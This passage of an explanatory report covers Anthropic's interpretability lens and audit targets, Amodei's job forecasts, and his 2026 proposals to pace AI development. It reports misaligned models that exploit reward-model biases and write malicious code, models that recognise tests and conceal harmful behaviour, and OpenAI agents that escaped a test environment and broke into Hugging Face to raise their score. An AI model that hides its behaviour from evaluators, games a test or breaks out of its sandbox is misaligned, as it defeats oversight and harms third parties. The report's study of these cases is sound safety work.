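2. They calculate how a tiny change in each of those numbers would affect the numbers in the last layer, from which the model chooses its words. They do this for the same position and for every later one. If raising a number in *h* by 0.01 raises a number in the last layer by 0.03, the effect is 3. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian.
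3. They average the tables over many positions in 1,000 different prompts. This gives one table, *J*, for each layer.
4. To read the activity in a new conversation, they multiply it by *J* and put the result through the model's own final step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

The scores are softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)), where *W* is the model's own table for turning activity into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the word scores into probabilities.

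The averaging separates what a piece of activity usually means from what it does in one prompt. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "yes" if a story mentions a dog. In that conversation, activity related to dogs makes the word "yes" more likely. In most other conversations, it makes "dog" more likely and has no particular effect on "yes". When the effects are averaged over 1,000 prompts, the link with "yes" mostly disappears, while the link with "dog" remains.

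In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model wrote only the numbers, while the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". Neither "halfway" nor "done" was in the prompt or the answer.

The researchers also tried the lens on two models they knew were misaligned. One had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the separate programs that score a model's answers during training, and the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In tests of alignment, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed the activity behind those words, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour it had been concealing.

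These results suggest that the lens can pick up deception that is missing from a model's written answers. They do not give a detection rate, though, and the researchers already knew what was wrong with the two misaligned models. An auditor who sees the word "trick" in the lens's output for an unfamiliar model has to find out whether the model is planning to deceive someone or just talking about card games.

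The lens also misses some kinds of activity. It reads only concepts that match a single token, which is a word or a piece of a word, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. It produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Most of a model's features lie outside the part the lens reads. When researchers suppress that part, the model can still write fluently but does poorly at complex reasoning. The lens may therefore be better at finding a deliberate plan than a habit such as flattery, which might not need complex reasoning.

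Researchers are still improving it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average. Their version sorts activity into groups, calculates a separate table for each, and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readings. It showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

Anthropic also asked outsiders to comment on the work. In the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Nanda reports that he reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. In his review, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he praises the research and predicts that the lens will be a "useful (but limited) tool" for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour during audits. Auditors would then have to test those explanations by other means.

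### Anthropic's own targets

In February 2026 Anthropic set a more specific target for interpretability, with a deadline of October 1. The target was part of a goal about Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company would use interpretability in its alignment assessments and aim for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would also test the assessments thoroughly, probably by running them on models it had deliberately misaligned.

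Anthropic had high confidence in the other parts of this goal but only "moderate confidence" in the parts about interpretability. One concern was that the company might not finish applying the methods to a new model before releasing it. That would be a serious weakness in a safety test, since some results would arrive after people had started using the model.

On October 19, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become "an important part" of its alignment assessments. All its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, contain evidence from interpretability. The company had tested its assessments on misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal while it considered which goals are most effective for alignment. None of the goals remaining on its public roadmap sets a target for interpretability.

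The update does not say whether interpretability provided the additional signal the company wanted, but it did at least sometimes. Besides the Sonnet 4.5 case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, their tool found signs that the model recognised some tests without mentioning it. However, interpretability could be featured in every system card even if it rarely changed the outcome of an assessment.

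The same update reports a clearer result for another of Anthropic's goals, which was to match the outsiders it pays for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human entries on 8 questions for each of 3 generations of its safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Anthropic had chosen this comparison in advance, so readers can see that it met the goal. It has published no comparable test for the 2027 goal.

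### The goal's wording against the record

The evidence is strongest for the "detect" part of the goal. Interpretability has uncovered problems in commercial models that ordinary tests missed, and Anthropic now looks for such problems routinely. In April 2025, Amodei could cite only an exercise with a planted flaw.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to interpretability. The three most successful tools in AuditBench do not look inside the model, and the companies combine several methods in practice. The distinction matters because Amodei wanted interpretability as an independent check on models that behave well only when somebody is watching, and behavioural tools are weakest there. It would not matter if the goal were for developers to detect most problems by any means.

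"Model problems" covers more than researchers have tested. The evidence is mostly about awareness of tests, hidden goals and other kinds of misalignment. Amodei's plan for a scan also included weaknesses that make jailbreaks possible and gaps in a model's abilities.

There is no good evidence that interpretability can detect most of a real model's problems, and no study seems to have measured what share it detects. Nobody has a full list of those problems, but companies could start with known incidents and check whether their tools would have raised an alarm beforehand. OpenAI already tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. This check is useful, but its results could be too favourable because incidents are recorded only if somebody notices them.

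Success rates on planted flaws are not a good substitute, because they depend heavily on which flaws the researchers choose. When the agent in AuditBench could read summaries of test conversations, it found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 with conversation alone. With the same summaries, its successes at finding a planted behaviour about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Which method finds "most" problems therefore depends on how often each behaviour appears in the benchmark.

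"Reliably" also lacks support. In AuditBench, how much interpretability tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model, and a developer facing an unknown flaw cannot tell which case applies. Audits of commercial models have no published false-alarm rate.

The deadline is less than four weeks away if it falls at the start of 2027, or almost 13 months away if it falls at the end of that year. On the earlier date, Anthropic could reasonably say that interpretability helps it detect some serious problems, but it has not shown that it can reliably detect most of them. The later date leaves time to build better tools and properly measure how reliably they detect problems. The models will also change by then, and if they write out less of their reasoning, the tools will have to find problems that developers can no longer catch by reading what a model writes.

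## Amodei's warnings about jobs and catastrophic risk

Amodei has warned about both dangerous AI models and job losses. Interpretability might help developers catch a dangerous model, but it would not prevent job losses, because even a safe model can replace workers.

### The jobs forecast

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, Amodei predicted in a May 2025 interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and that it could raise US unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. He described one possible future in which cancer is cured and the economy grows at 10% a year, but "20% of people don't have jobs".

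Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10%. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who don't have a job. If law firms stop hiring graduates, entry-level jobs disappear, but graduates who become teachers or go back to university don't count as unemployed.

The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, according to official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). That implies a labour force of about 172 million, so a rate of 10% would mean about 17 million unemployed people, and 20% would mean about 35 million.

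Losses of entry-level office jobs alone probably couldn't push unemployment to the top of this range. If AI eliminated half of these jobs and nobody who lost one found other work, there would have to be about 21 million of them at the start for unemployment to rise from 4% to 10%, which is about 10 million more unemployed people. For unemployment to reach 20%, there would have to be about 55 million, nearly a third of the labour force. AI would have to eliminate many other jobs too, or the losses would have to set off a wider recession.

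### Amodei's change of framing

In May 2026 Amodei described the future of work differently. On stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that he drew on two older ideas:

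- Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If AI does a share *p* of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the old speed, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.9 that is ten.
- The Jevons paradox comes from the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. In the same way, cheaper legal work might lead people to buy much more of it.

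Whether jobs survive depends on how much demand grows. If lawyers become ten times as productive and demand for legal work rises tenfold, the same number of lawyers stay employed. If demand rises only fourfold, 60% of them are no longer needed.

Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption". Lichtenberg points out that the Jevons paradox takes time to work because workers have to retrain and employers have to find new work for them. Lichtenberg suspects that Amodei either changed his mind because of new evidence or found the old message too politically damaging.

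Amodei's view may have changed less than his emphasis. He had made much the same caveat in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, when he argued that the speed of AI might overwhelm the Jevons effect. In June he wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant, lasting job loss whatever companies did to prevent it. He asked governments to track job losses more closely and to reward employers who avoid layoffs. He also proposed wage insurance, which would pay the $20,000 difference to a worker who moves from a $70,000 job to a $50,000 one. If demand for labour fell permanently, he thought a universal basic income might be necessary.

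### What the employment figures show

In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, summarises his evidence. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory also found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs.

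The comparison between occupations is better evidence than the national rate, which also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI. But it could miss the people Amodei was most worried about. Official statistics sort unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't appear under any occupation. McCrory himself notes that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs has slowed over the past year. Amodei predicted a change in that direction, but the slowdown is far smaller than the loss of half the jobs.

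The national unemployment rate has fallen since then, partly because the labour force has shrunk. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and that the labour force has shrunk by 1 million in a year. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so AI could in principle be pushing people out of work without raising the rate. But so far this effect is too small to make the forecast correct, because even if all of the missing million were counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%.

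These figures rule out the fastest version of Amodei's forecast, in which unemployment would have reached 10% about a year after the interview. They are much weaker evidence about 2030. A steady climb from 4% to 10% by May 2030 would add about a seventh of a percentage point every month, and no climb like that has begun. However, Axios describes employers replacing people "almost overnight" once AI is good enough, in which case the figures would look normal until shortly before the losses.

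McCrory doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027, a forecast that will be easier to check than Amodei's. Both could be right, since McCrory accepts that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation. If unemployment reaches 10%, economists will still have to find out whether AI caused it, and comparisons like McCrory's will be more useful for that than the headline rate.

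### The essays of 2026

Amodei's warnings about catastrophic risk led him to ask for steadily stronger government action during 2026.

| Essay | What Amodei wanted governments to do |
|---|---|
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (January) | Make companies disclose their safety practices, and go further only if the evidence of danger grows |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June) | Require independent tests of the most powerful models, and block the release of dangerous ones |
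| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September) | Require outside evaluators inside AI companies, help the companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and seek coordination with China |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November) | Impose a waiting period before a new model can help to build the next, and block training as well as release when safety falls behind |

In the January essay, Amodei warned that AI systems might act against their developers' intentions or help someone make a biological weapon. He wrote that a government or company might use AI to seize power, and that an autocracy might use it to watch and control its people. He also warned that AI could replace human labour so generally that it would leave a lasting class of unemployed or very badly paid people.

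Amodei's remedies were fairly modest. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that, for misbehaving AI, he proposed training models on a written constitution, monitoring them constantly, publishing what the monitoring finds, and passing transparency laws. He wanted rules to be as light as possible because regulation often backfires and because people who doubted the risks might be right. He thought much stronger action might become necessary, but only with better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

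The press made the essay sound more certain than it was. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a warning that superhuman AI "will cause civilization-level damage" unless people intervene quickly and intelligently. Amodei had written that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

By June Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that leading AI systems pose serious cybersecurity risks, and he expected biological risks to follow soon. He now compared AI models to aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground if they fail its safety tests. He wanted the law to limit the government's power to a few specific dangers and to guard against political favouritism.

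Amodei said he hadn't asked for this sooner because Anthropic had learned from its own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements could direct 95% of a company's compliance work to things that matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. A legislature would also find such a list much harder to correct than a company would.

The June essay deals with the abuse of power as well as accidents. Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and to stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. He also wanted anyone facing legal or regulatory action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He didn't think companies could safely be trusted with the technology either, and wanted checks on them.

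### Why he decided to slow down

In September Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow the development of more capable models. One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic document, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company added to its internal software in May 2026, up from below 10% before early 2025. Engineers were also adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, although more code doesn't always mean more progress.

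Better evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

A made-up example shows why this worries people. Suppose a company takes six months to build a new model, and each model makes the work on the next one 50% faster. The second takes four months, the third less than three, and the sixth about 24 days. All six take about 16 months, instead of the three years they would take at the original pace. Safety researchers would have four months to study the first model before the second arrived, but only about 24 days to study the more capable fifth model before the sixth. In reality, chip shortages and training time would probably slow the later steps.

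Amodei's other reason was an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on the test. Nobody had told them to attack it. Hugging Face discovered and contained the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to Fortune (2026).

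The damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a group might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He didn't explain how he arrived at these figures. The incident does show that agents can attack a real company while pursuing a test score. Amodei acknowledged that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

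Others in the industry reacted similarly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter on pacing frontier AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

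The prisoner's dilemma in Axios's headline is a problem from game theory. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but each one does better by carrying on whether or not its rivals slow down, so they all carry on. Binding rules are one solution, because a company that slows down then knows its rivals must too.

### The speed limit and its critics

In November Amodei proposed a rule requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself in the meantime. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, lists other steps the company took alongside this wait and the delay to its next model. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its defences against misuse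 improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

In the example above, waiting 14 days after each of the six models would add 12 weeks in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. A fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up, since 14 days adds about 8% to a six-month period but 58% to a 24-day one.

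The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. Amodei is offering to slow to 85, and Häggström wants him to stop. The comparison assumes that the cliff is close and that drivers can't learn where it is while moving. Amodei thinks developers can learn a great deal from studying current models, so he values extra time even if development continues.

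### Whether the warnings serve Anthropic

Critics have long accused Amodei of using fear to help his company. Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its biggest firms. A $10 million safety test, for example, would hardly matter to Anthropic but could ruin a small competitor. Strict rules could also be especially hard on open models, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

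Yann LeCun made this accusation in November 2025, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released open models of its own. Anthropic had just announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, and a US senator had expressed alarm. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes LeCun's reply: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He accused them of using "dubious studies" to get open models "regulated out of existence".

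Amodei doesn't seem to have answered LeCun directly. In a television interview that month he denied a related charge, that Anthropic's safety work was "safety theater". He also said he was uncomfortable with a few companies making such important decisions, and gave this as a reason for regulation. In September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture, and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". But he has admitted that the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

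In the May 2025 interview, Amodei also pointed to a proposal that would cost him money, a "token tax" that might take 3% of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. In November 2026, he wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. Karpf noted in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, and argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company had already adopted many of the practices it wanted the government to require of everyone.

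Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators working in a company's offices can hold it to account. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf expects evaluators without legal backing to be outmatched or to take better-paid jobs at the company they are watching.

The November proposals partly answer these objections. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators and to keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with safety rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for this. The proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare most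 small developers, though not necessarily the makers of the strongest open models.

Amodei argues that a leading company can raise safety standards across the industry, because competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the AI race. Mowshowitz thinks the higher standards don't justify the faster race, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

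It is hard to judge Anthropic's motives from how much it has lost by slowing down. Its shares rose by about 8% the day it announced a delay to its next model, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was also facing growing criticism from former allies in AI safety. The 14-day delay is also much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose. That could mean Anthropic puts business first, or that no company can risk a long delay while its rivals carry on.

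The accusation of self-interest matters most where the evidence comes from Anthropic alone, as with the figures on how much of its code Claude writes. It matters less for the jobs forecast, which anyone can compare with official statistics and which Anthropic's head of economics has publicly disputed. It also matters less for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a competitor's agents and which the victim discovered and reported to the police without Anthropic's help.
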